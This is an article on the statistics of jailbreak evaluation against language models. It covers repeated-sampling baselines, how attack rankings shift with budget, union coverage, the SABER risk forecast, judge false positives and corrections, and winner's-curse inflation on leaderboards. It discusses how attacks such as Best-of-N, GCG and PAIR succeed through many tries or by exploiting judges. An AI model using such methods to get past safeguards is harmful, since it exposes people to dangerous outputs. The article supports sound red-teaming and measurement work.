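Caution is warranted because the two teams used different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and many of the requests were mild. Chu's team had already reported a success rate of 0.31 for single, unchanged requests, and Chouldechova's team found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied. By comparison, Nguyen and colleagues' 100 repetitions at a default temperature reached only 50% under their language-model judge. The baseline's strength evidently depends on the model, the requests and the judge, so evaluators need to measure it for each comparison.

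Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unchanged requests twice, once with a single response and once with the same settings and number of allowed responses as the attack. The difference between the two scores is the benefit of more tries. The attack's score minus the larger of the two is the benefit of changing the prompt. Without the second run, a paper can credit the prompt with gains that came from extra tries.

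### The winner can depend on the budget

He et al. tested 11 attacks under shared budgets, counting every response from the target model as one call. They chose target calls because every attack needs them and evaluators can count them even for a closed model. On 200 objectives against Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack led the Best-of-N attack by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls.

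The early lead is about 3.5 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The later one is about 1.9, so it could be chance, and it is safer to conclude only that TAP's lead disappeared. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of 159 objectives and the trained model on 75.2%.

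Which attack is better may therefore depend on the attacker's budget. An attacker who expects a ban after five requests should prefer a different method from one who can make thousands. He et al. recommend publishing the whole curve of ASR against budget, so readers can look up the budget they care about.

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still use different amounts of computation. ReNeLLM, the attack with the highest average ASR in He and colleagues' tests, needed an average of only 3.9 target calls per objective, but it achieved this by calling its helper model many times. No attack that used a helper model was efficient in both target calls and helper calls. He and colleagues report helper calls separately because an attacker may have plenty of computing power but little access to the target, or the reverse.

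### Choosing a configuration and trying them all

Papers also report the success rate of the "best" of several attack configurations, which differs from the rate of success within K tries even when there are K configurations. Suppose there are five objectives, and configuration A succeeds on objectives 1 and 2 while configuration B succeeds on 3, 4 and 5. The best configuration scores 60%, but an attacker who tries both on every objective scores 100%.

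The difference lies in when the selection happens:

- Success within K tries = average over objectives of (1 if any try succeeds, otherwise 0)
- Best configuration's ASR = highest value, over configurations, of (average success over objectives)

An attacker who tries every configuration can select a different one for each objective. The best configuration's ASR measures the success of an attacker who uses one configuration throughout. That is also reasonable to measure, but the evaluator must choose the configuration using objectives other than the scored ones. If the evaluator chooses it by its total on the scored objectives, the winner will tend to be a configuration that was lucky on them, and its score will tend to be too high. This gives a method with 36 configurations an advantage over a rival with only one, because it has 36 chances at a lucky total.

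Union coverage is the share of objectives on which at least one tested configuration succeeds. It measures the success of an attacker who tries them all, and a defender can use it to see how much remains exposed after fixing the most obvious problem. In one of Maple and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 36 configurations succeeded on 17 of 100 objectives, and the union covered 43. A developer who completely blocked the best configuration would still be exposed on at least 26 objectives. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration of the same attack reached 81% and the union reached 100%.

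Maple and colleagues interpret such gaps as evidence that configurations complement each other by breaking different objectives. That is probably part of the explanation, but a union also contains more tries. In their tests of the attack PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best template scored 69% in up to three rounds, and the union of three templates scored 88% in up to nine. With one round per template, the union scored 48%, so the best template alone did better when both were limited to three rounds. Running the best template three times, with new seeds, would show how much of the rise from 69% to 88% came from using different templates rather than from more tries.

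Union coverage can also never fall when an evaluator adds a configuration, so it cannot fairly rank a method tested with 36 configurations against one tested with nine. But it is more useful than the best score as a list of what a defender still has to fix.

### Estimating the risk from many tries

Measuring success within 1,000 tries directly is expensive: 159 objectives would need up to 159,000 responses. Feng and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SABER, which predicts the result from a smaller number of tries. It works in three steps:

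1. Run n tries on each objective and count the successes.
2. Estimate how the probability of success varies across objectives, assuming that it follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, α and β).
3. Use the fitted curve to predict the ASR for N tries, where N is larger than n.

Under the beta assumption, the share of objectives that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). Starting from the share measured at n tries gives

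ASR within N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR within n tries) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 75% of objectives within 100 tries, and α is 0.37. With 1,000 tries, the share of objectives on which it still fails would be 25% times (1/10)^0.37 (about 0.43), or about 11%, for a predicted ASR of 89%. A smaller α would mean that more of the remaining objectives have success rates near zero, so extra tries would help less.

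Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They collected 10,000 samples for each objective to establish the true rates, then used 100 of them to predict the ASR within 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method of putting each objective's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N was off by 12.04 points on average, partly because it predicts that an objective with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. SABER's largest error was about six points, and nine of its 12 predictions were too low, so the real risk will probably be somewhat higher than its forecast.

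The beta assumption passed the team's statistical checks in nine of the 12 cases. Its basic form implies that an attacker will achieve every objective given enough tries. This is wrong if a filter blocks certain requests every time, and Feng and colleagues offer a variant that allows for objectives that can't be achieved.

Testing more objectives cannot remove the need for such an assumption. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n tries per task generally do not determine the success rate for more than n tries, even with an unlimited number of tasks. This is because tasks with success rates of one in 1,000 and one in a million look almost the same after 100 tries but very different after 10,000. In four sets of results on mathematics and programming problems, 16 tries per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 tries uncertain by factors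 ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. With 64 tries, the uncertainty for the two sets from the MATH benchmark was only about 3%. SABER's accuracy at ten times the measured budget is therefore believable, but it doesn't justify a forecast for a million tries.

SABER also requires independent tries. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which developed a similar beta-based forecast before SABER, explicitly excludes attacks that adapt to previous responses. Many attacks used in leaderboards adapt in this way, so evaluators still have to measure them at the budget in question.

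### Would the attacker have the same information?

The objection about real attackers is sound when an attacker could select the same way the evaluator does. A useful test is whether the attacker would have the same information when choosing.

| What the evaluator selects | Would an attacker have the information? |
|---|---|
| Any successful response among K tries on an objective | Yes, if the attacker can recognise a success |
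| A configuration that did best on separate practice objectives | Yes, if the attacker can practise too |
| The configuration with the highest total on the scored objectives | No, because an attacker facing a new objective has no results for it yet |
| The best of five seeds, by total score | No, because an attacker cannot tell in advance which seed will be lucky |
| The judge or the subset of objectives that gives the highest score | No, because neither choice helps an attacker to get a harmful response |

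The best score among five seeds does not represent any attacker's expected success rate. An attacker with one try per objective should expect the average seed's score, which is lower. An attacker with five tries can use all five seeds on every objective and succeed wherever at least one seed does, so their score is at least as high as the best seed's and usually higher.

A score that passes the test is legitimate, but ranking two methods also requires giving both attackers the same budget and the same freedom to practise. Generation Exploitation's 392 responses fairly represent a patient attacker. They became misleading only when Huang's team compared them with a single response from GCG.

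Recognising a success can be the hardest condition to meet. An attacker who asks for code can often run it to see whether it works, but one who asks for technical instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, and 392 responses could contain many of each. An evaluator who lets an expert judge search all of them and counts any correct one as a success credits the attacker with the expert's knowledge as well as the tries.

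## Judge errors that look like successful attacks

An automated judge that checks 392 responses can also report a success when all 392 are failures. Every judge accepts some failed attacks and misses some real successes. These error rates vary across attacks and target models, which can distort rankings much more than uniform error rates would.

### The expected score under an imperfect judge

Take an attack that collects one response per objective, and write α for its true success rate, the share of objectives on which it really succeeds under some definition of success. Two rates describe the judge:

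- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge marks as successes.

Real successes make up a share α of the objectives, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

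expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its expected ASR is simply α.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models. The true success rate is 50% on both, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for model A and 60% for model B. Working backwards from those figures gives the judge's error rates:

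- Model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge makes 20 mistakes per 100 responses from each model. For model A, it misses 12 successful attacks and counts 8 failed attacks as successes. For model B, it misses 5 successful attacks and counts 15 failed ones as successes.

Testing more objectives only makes this error look more convincing. With 100 objectives per model, the 14-point gap is about two standard errors, just enough for p < 0.05. With 1,000 objectives, it is more than six. The significance test is working correctly in both cases, because the judge does mark more successes for model B. But the test uses only the judge's verdicts, so it cannot detect errors in them.

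Equal error rates do less harm. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for two attacks, subtracting one attack's formula from the other's gives

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for both attacks shrinks a true gap of ten points to six. The better attack still comes out ahead on average, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The judge's errors can create a lead by themselves only if the error rates differ between the attacks.

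False positives matter most against well-defended models, where nearly all responses are failures. If α is 2%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%, the expected ASR is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the recorded successes are false.

### Why error rates differ

Some models give non-compliant responses that look compliant. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

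Attacks can differ in the same way. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that commonly used judges count certain hallucinated answers as successful attacks. These answers look harmful but contain invented material. Chouldechova's team suggests that attacks which add nonsense text to a prompt may produce more of these answers, and so score higher without succeeding more often. In the Generation Exploitation study, the judge also counted responses containing only special marker tokens as successful, until Huang's team filtered them out.

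A response's style can also cause a judge to miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left responses just as harmful raised a judge's false-negative rate (the share of real successes it misses) by up to 24 percentage points. A model with an unusual writing style could therefore appear safer than it is.

### How false positives accumulate over many tries

The response budget is another source of unequal errors. Suppose an attack collects K responses per objective and scores a success if the judge accepts any of them. If all K are failures, and the judge wrongly accepts each one with probability f, independently of the others, then

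P(at least one false success) = 1 − (1 − f)^K.

This is the same formula as for real successes within K tries. If f is 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 1% for a single response, about 10% for ten and 63% for 100. An attack with 100 tries would therefore score about 63% against a model that never complied, even though the judge labels 99% of the responses correctly.

Missed successes, by contrast, matter less as the number of attempts grows, because a judge that misses one real success may detect the next. At large budgets, most of the errors therefore favour the attack.

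Like the formula for real successes, this one can overestimate the total when objectives differ. Suppose the judge's average error rate is still 1%, but all its errors fall on a tenth of the objectives, where it wrongly accepts 10% of responses. After 100 tries per objective, it will wrongly accept at least one response for almost every objective in that tenth and none for the rest, so the false ASR is about 10% instead of 63%. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the false ASR from the average error rate alone.

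Beyer and colleagues also warn about false positives in attacks that make many attempts. The risk is greater when an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, because the search can settle on responses that the judge scores too highly.

### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila, looked for these problems by comparing judges with people. It used 100 objectives drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard test set, and four open-weight target models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B.

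The team chose five attacks that depend on judges to different degrees. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 times per objective and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's feedback during its search. The team classified the other three (repeated direct requests, GCG and PAIR) as independent of judge feedback, although it mentions a judge when describing PAIR.

Labelling every response by hand would have cost too much, so the team first ran a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge on all of them, and people labelled only those it marked as successes. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labels measure compliance, not accuracy, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

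For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, team members labelled 2,370 responses, and outside workers who had passed a ten-example quiz labelled another 4,272. When the team reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. The total is 6,642, which matches the conference abstract. The 6,442 that appears once in the full text is a slip.

The full text also appears to swap two percentages. It describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give 22% and 78%. The counts are more believable because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher harm score from 1 to 5, which would be impossible if 78% had scored 3 or more. So human labelers judged nearly four in five of the "successes" they checked to be failures.

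The team next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The 2,746 test responses included equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a chart caption.

Judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Across all attacks, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one model holds for another.

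Moving the threshold for a positive verdict would not have solved the problem. The team calculated how often JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. A judge that guesses would do so 50% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG.

The "coin flip" in the title describes difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already marked as successful attacks. This leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly, so a judge's accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher. The audit also can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the responses it rejected.

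Difficult cases still determine many scores, because an attack that makes many attempts needs only one accepted response to be counted as successful on an objective. The team corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest.

The evidence that attacks learn to exploit judges is weaker. As the searches progressed, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, but judge scores did not consistently rise either. The labelled responses had all passed StrongREJECT, which also made early and late responses more alike.

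### The same responses under different judges

Beyer and colleagues ran a much larger comparison without human labels, in which two judges graded the same 5,269,564 responses. The gap between the judges reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Both judges saw the same responses, so luck in the attacks cannot explain the gap. The comparison shows that changing the judge can affect some attacks far more than others, though it doesn't show which judge was right.

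Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide human labels for a smaller set in *JailMeter*. They collected 330 responses from GPT-4o-mini to 11 attacks, excluding responses with stock refusal phrases, and labelled a response as a success only if it answered the original request completely and clearly. By that standard, about 22% were successes. They then tested eight existing judges, five of which appear below. The last column is calculated from their reported precision and recall.

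| Judge, by the work that used it | Accuracy | Real successes it found | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ (refusal phrases, then Llama Guard) | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT (language model with written criteria) | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| ADC (fine-tuned classifier) | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
| PastTense (language model with a scoring prompt) | 69.4% | 75.3% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |

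Depending on the judge, the same set of responses could give an ASR of 0%, 92% or several values in between. A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to which value is closest to the true rate. The I-FSJ judge labelled every attack a failure, yet it was right 77.9% of the time because most of the attacks had failed. StrongREJECT and the ADC classifier have almost the same accuracy, but one counts far too few successes and the other far too many.

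The disagreement is partly about what counts as a success. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer, whereas the Munich and Montreal team counted partial compliance. A judge built for one definition will make "errors" under the other. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until the evaluator defines success.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench and found that they both accepted failed attacks and missed successful ones. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, but only 83.5% of the responses it marked as successes were real successes, so it would overstate the true success rate by about a sixth. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the real successes.

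### Choosing a judge after seeing the scores

Each additional judge gives an evaluator another comparison to choose from. If two attacks are equally good, four independent tests at the 5% level have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck. The chance is somewhat lower when four judges grade the same responses. This calculation leaves out the judges' biases. An evaluator who picks the most favourable judge also tends to pick the one whose errors most favour the new attack, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove that bias.

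Changing the judge can reverse the ranking, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues point to another case in the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of objectives against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. A researcher could therefore have presented either model as the safer one by choosing which judge's results to report.

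Vulnerability scanners, which run large collections of attacks and grade the results automatically, have the same weakness. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that evaluators grading the same responses disagreed in 22 of 25 attack categories. Even with a single judge, researchers must choose its settings, and Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing only the judge's temperature moved the attack success rate for single tries by up to 54 points.

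Beijing-AISI's PandaGuard board reports results from four judges, so readers can see whether a lead depends on the judge. But an author who cites the board could still choose to quote only one of the four results, so authors need to name their main judge before anyone sees the scores.

### Checking and correcting the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking 100 examples by hand. In one of their examples, a difference has a p-value of about 0.004 with an automated judge and about 0.38 with human labels. This shows that a very small p-value can depend on who does the grading. It doesn't prove that judge errors caused the difference, because a p-value can also rise when people label fewer responses.

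The check has to cover each attack and each target model, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to report the judge's performance separately for each. The sample must also include responses the judge rejected, because accepted responses alone can reveal false positives but not missed successes.

With both error rates in hand, an evaluator can rearrange the judge-error formula to estimate the true rate:

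α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A in the earlier example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For model B, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false 14-point gap disappears.

In practice, the evaluator has only estimates of the error rates. Suppose a team tests two models on 1,000 objectives each and hand-labels 100 responses from each model, half of them real successes. Each model's corrected score then has a standard error of about seven points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about ten. With that many labels, the team can identify a very bad judge but can't reliably rank two models with similar scores. The correction also becomes unreliable as the TPR approaches the FPR, because it divides by the difference between them. When the two rates are equal, the judge is no better than chance, and its verdicts contain no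 information about how many attacks succeeded.

For an attack with many trials, the error rates in the formula must be those of the final verdict on each objective at the budget used. A per-response FPR of 1% is therefore the wrong input for a score based on 100 responses.

Gao recommends the simpler correction that the Munich and Montreal team used, which multiplies the ASR by precision. This removes false positives but ignores missed successes. The full version is

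α = ASR × precision / recall,

so leaving out recall makes the estimate too low whenever the judge misses anything. Precision also changes with the true success rate. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of about 95% when half the attacks succeed, but only 27% when 2% do. A precision measured on a strong attack would therefore flatter a weak one.

Multiplying by precision also underestimates success when the judge has accepted several responses for the same objective. If each accepted response has a 22% chance of being a real success and the errors are independent, five give a 71% chance of at least one real success. The Munich and Montreal team therefore suggests collecting several accepted responses instead of stopping at the first. The gain will be smaller if all five are the same kind of evasion.

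The team also offers a reduced test set of the 41 objectives on which judges did best, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team chose these objectives for the judges' high accuracy on them. The smaller set also leaves out kinds of harm that are hard to judge, so it measures something narrower.

### A final judge that the attack never used

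If an attack uses a judge during its search, a different judge should give the final grade. That judge should grade only the response that the attack selects. If it looks for a success among all 100 responses, its own false positives accumulate in the same way.

Suppose a judge scores 100 failed responses and has a 63% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. If the attack sends one accepted response to a second judge with a 1% error rate, and the two judges' errors are independent, the chance of a false success falls to about 0.6%. If the second judge shares half of the first one's errors, the chance is still above 30%.

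The audit suggests that judges share many of their errors. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right only 17% of the time on responses that the other three had all misjudged. On several objectives, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Requiring judges to agree, as Timm and colleagues do, therefore gives less protection than it would if the judges' errors were independent. However, the three graders Timm and colleagues use check different things, so they may share fewer errors.

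Huang's team trained Generation Exploitation's scoring model and its judge in the same way, on different data from the same source. Using the judge for both jobs barely changed the score, which could mean that both models were accurate or that they made the same mistakes.

Adding a verification step can still help. In *When Scanners Lie*, doing so raised the evaluators' reliability from 72% to 89%. Human review is the most direct check on errors that automated judges share. To remove false positives, people need to read only the selected responses that the final judge accepted. Even so, a board the size of PandaGuard's, with 19 attacks, 49 models and 100 objectives, could require up to 93,100 readings.

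## Why the top score among many is too high

Even with a perfect judge, the highest of many scores tends to overstate the true performance. Every measured ASR is a true rate plus some luck. An evaluator who picks the top score is selecting partly for luck, which won't carry over to a new set of objectives. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

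### Thirty configurations that are equally good

Suppose an attack has 30 configurations, each with a true ASR of 50%, and an evaluator runs each of them on 100 objectives. Each score then has a standard error of five percentage points. A configuration chosen in advance would score 50% on average, but if the evaluator reports the highest of the 30 scores, the reported score will be above 50% on average.

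Write the score of configuration j as

score_j = 50% + e_j,

where e_j is its luck, which averages zero. The true rates are all the same, so the top score belongs to the luckiest configuration:

expected top score = 50% + expected value of the largest e_j.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 30 errors is, on average, about 2.04 standard errors above zero. The expected top score is therefore 50 + 2.04 × 5, or about 60%. An equally good method tested in only one configuration would score 50% on average and appear about ten points worse.

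The errors won't be independent if all the configurations run on the same objectives. Suppose half of all possible objectives are easy and half are hard, and every configuration succeeds on 85% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. A random list of 100 objectives might contain 57 easy ones, which would raise every configuration's expected score from 50% to about 55%. Across such random lists, the scores of any two configurations would have a correlation of about 0.5.

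Shared luck does no harm here, because it moves all 30 scores together and cannot affect which one comes first. Only the luck peculiar to each configuration matters. If the correlation is ρ, that part has a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − ρ) points, so

expected inflation = 2.04 × 5 × √(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 the inflation is about seven points, and the expected top score is 57%. For ρ = 1 it is zero, because 30 configurations that always succeed and fail together amount to one configuration.

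The inflation grows quickly over the first few configurations and slowly after that. The same calculation for other numbers of equally good configurations, still with a true ASR of 50% and 100 objectives, gives:

| Configurations tried | Expected top score, independent errors | Expected top score, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 52% |
| 10 | 58% | 55% |
| 30 | 60% | 57% |
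| 100 | 63% | 59% |

Adding objectives reduces the inflation, but slowly. An evaluator would need about 2,600 objectives to bring it below two percentage points for 30 independent configurations. The inflation also persists when success rates are low. If all 30 configurations have a true ASR of 10%, the standard error is only three points, but the top score will still average more than 16%.

The winner's curse is worst when configurations are equally good, and it is small when one is clearly better. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With true success rates of 50% and 50.5%, the winner scored 51.5% on average, although its true rate averaged 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and the expected inflation was below 0.01 points.

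### Estimating the inflation on real leaderboards

On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true rates, so nobody can simply subtract them from the scores. Xu's team estimates the inflation by resampling the tasks:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per model.
2. Draw a smaller set of tasks from the table at random, allowing repeats. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, the set has 268. Each draw takes a whole row, so that all models face the same tasks.
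3. Rank the models on this smaller set. For the model in first place, subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the smaller set.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Scale the average down, because a smaller set is noisier than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published top score.

The full benchmark stands in for the unknown truth, and each smaller set stands in for a benchmark. The method measures how far a winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark, and assumes that the winning score on the full benchmark exceeds the truth in a similar way. The same procedure gives a correction for every other rank. For example, scores near the bottom of a leaderboard tend to be too low because bad luck helped put them there.

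The method deliberately draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. When two models are nearly tied, the small gap between them is mostly luck, and full-sized resampling would count too much of it as a real difference. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the method removed about 85% of the inflation in the winner's score, compared with 68% for full-sized resampling.

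The team also tested the method on real results from 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

On the full benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven of the 14 were above one point. The team also grouped models into tiers. It recorded the range of ranks each model occupied across the resamples, excluding the most extreme 10% at each end, and put neighbouring models in the same tier if their ranges all shared at least one rank. The models in a tier cannot be ordered with much confidence from the benchmark, but they may still differ in ability.

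| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction to the top score (points) | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 1.90 | 4 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

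The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the correction also depends on how close the models' scores are. The telecom benchmark, which has 114 tasks, has a small correction because one model was clearly ahead.

On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues found that the top score rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

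This comparison suggests that seven records were false, but doesn't prove it. The 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders in early 2026, and inflation may have been different for earlier ones. Each old record was also a top score, so it was probably inflated too, which would cancel some of the inflation in the gap between old and new. It is safer to conclude only that increases this small don't establish that the new leader is better.

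The correction can subtract too much when the winner is far ahead. In the simulation with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points when the right amount was close to zero. It accounts for luck in which tasks are on the benchmark, but not for luck in the models' responses or errors by a judge. It also uses only published results, so if a company tests 27 versions of a model and submits one, the correction can't account for the other 26.

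### Variants that never reach the board

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous responses to the same prompt. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Some companies tested several variants of a model there before release. A company could then release its favourite variant, and the scores of the others stayed private. Using votes collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision.

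To see what this might be worth, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of roughly 20 points on each, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives a larger effect, about 100 points from ten variants.)

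LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company may test as many variants as the system has room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It also objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. In LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena considered the two scores for the same model unremarkable because their margins of error overlap.

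That last objection is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. The gap between two identical copies has to be noise, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces the winner's curse. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher score of two identical copies would then be about six points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high. These figures assume independent errors, which is reasonable here because different users vote on each copy. Four times as many votes would halve the 22 points to 11.

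The two sides are also partly measuring different things. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the researchers' simulation combines luck with real differences between variants. A company that finds and releases a better variant has improved its product, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck makes the score misleading. LMArena simulated identical submissions, so its 11 points estimate luck alone, while the 50 points include real differences between variants.

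LMArena's other defence is that new users keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of early luck fades. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label its released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This is a reasonable remedy for luck, but it does less about unequal effort. A company that tests 27 variants can still beat a company that tests only one, even if the second company's models are better on average.

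LMArena's first public reply stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this missed the point, because a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release. Neither side was neutral. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

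Outsiders usually can't find out how many variants a company tried, so they can't calculate the right correction. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

Testing many variants inflates the top score less when the variants are similar. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together, and testing many of them gives fewer chances at a lucky score than testing as many unrelated models. Yang and Chen therefore report a curve for each lead. It shows the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead would still be statistically significant, given an assumed lowest correlation between any two of them.

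Suppose the curve has a height of 17 at a correlation of 0.56. If every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would survive up to 17 variants, but not 27. Readers can use the curve to see what they would have to assume about the number of variants and their correlation to trust the lead, but not to estimate how many variants the company tested.

The assumption has to be about the lowest correlation rather than the average because a company might test 20 near-copies and one very different model. The average correlation would then be high, but the different model would still be an extra chance at a lucky score.

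Yang and Chen calculate how large a lead has to be for 27 variants, in standard errors of the difference, and how many independent tries would require the same lead. A single variant chosen in advance would need a lead of 1.64 standard errors.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed with 27 variants (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
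| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

The 27 correlated variants are equivalent to about 5 to 19 independent ones. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival model. The four correlations are illustrations based on public models, and a company's private variants could be more or less alike.

Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared 394 pairs of models in neighbouring positions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model was not significantly better, even with no allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

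This result gives a reader almost no reason to prefer a model on this leaderboard to the one directly below it. But with 395 models on the board, neighbours were bound to be close, and models 50 places apart may well differ significantly.

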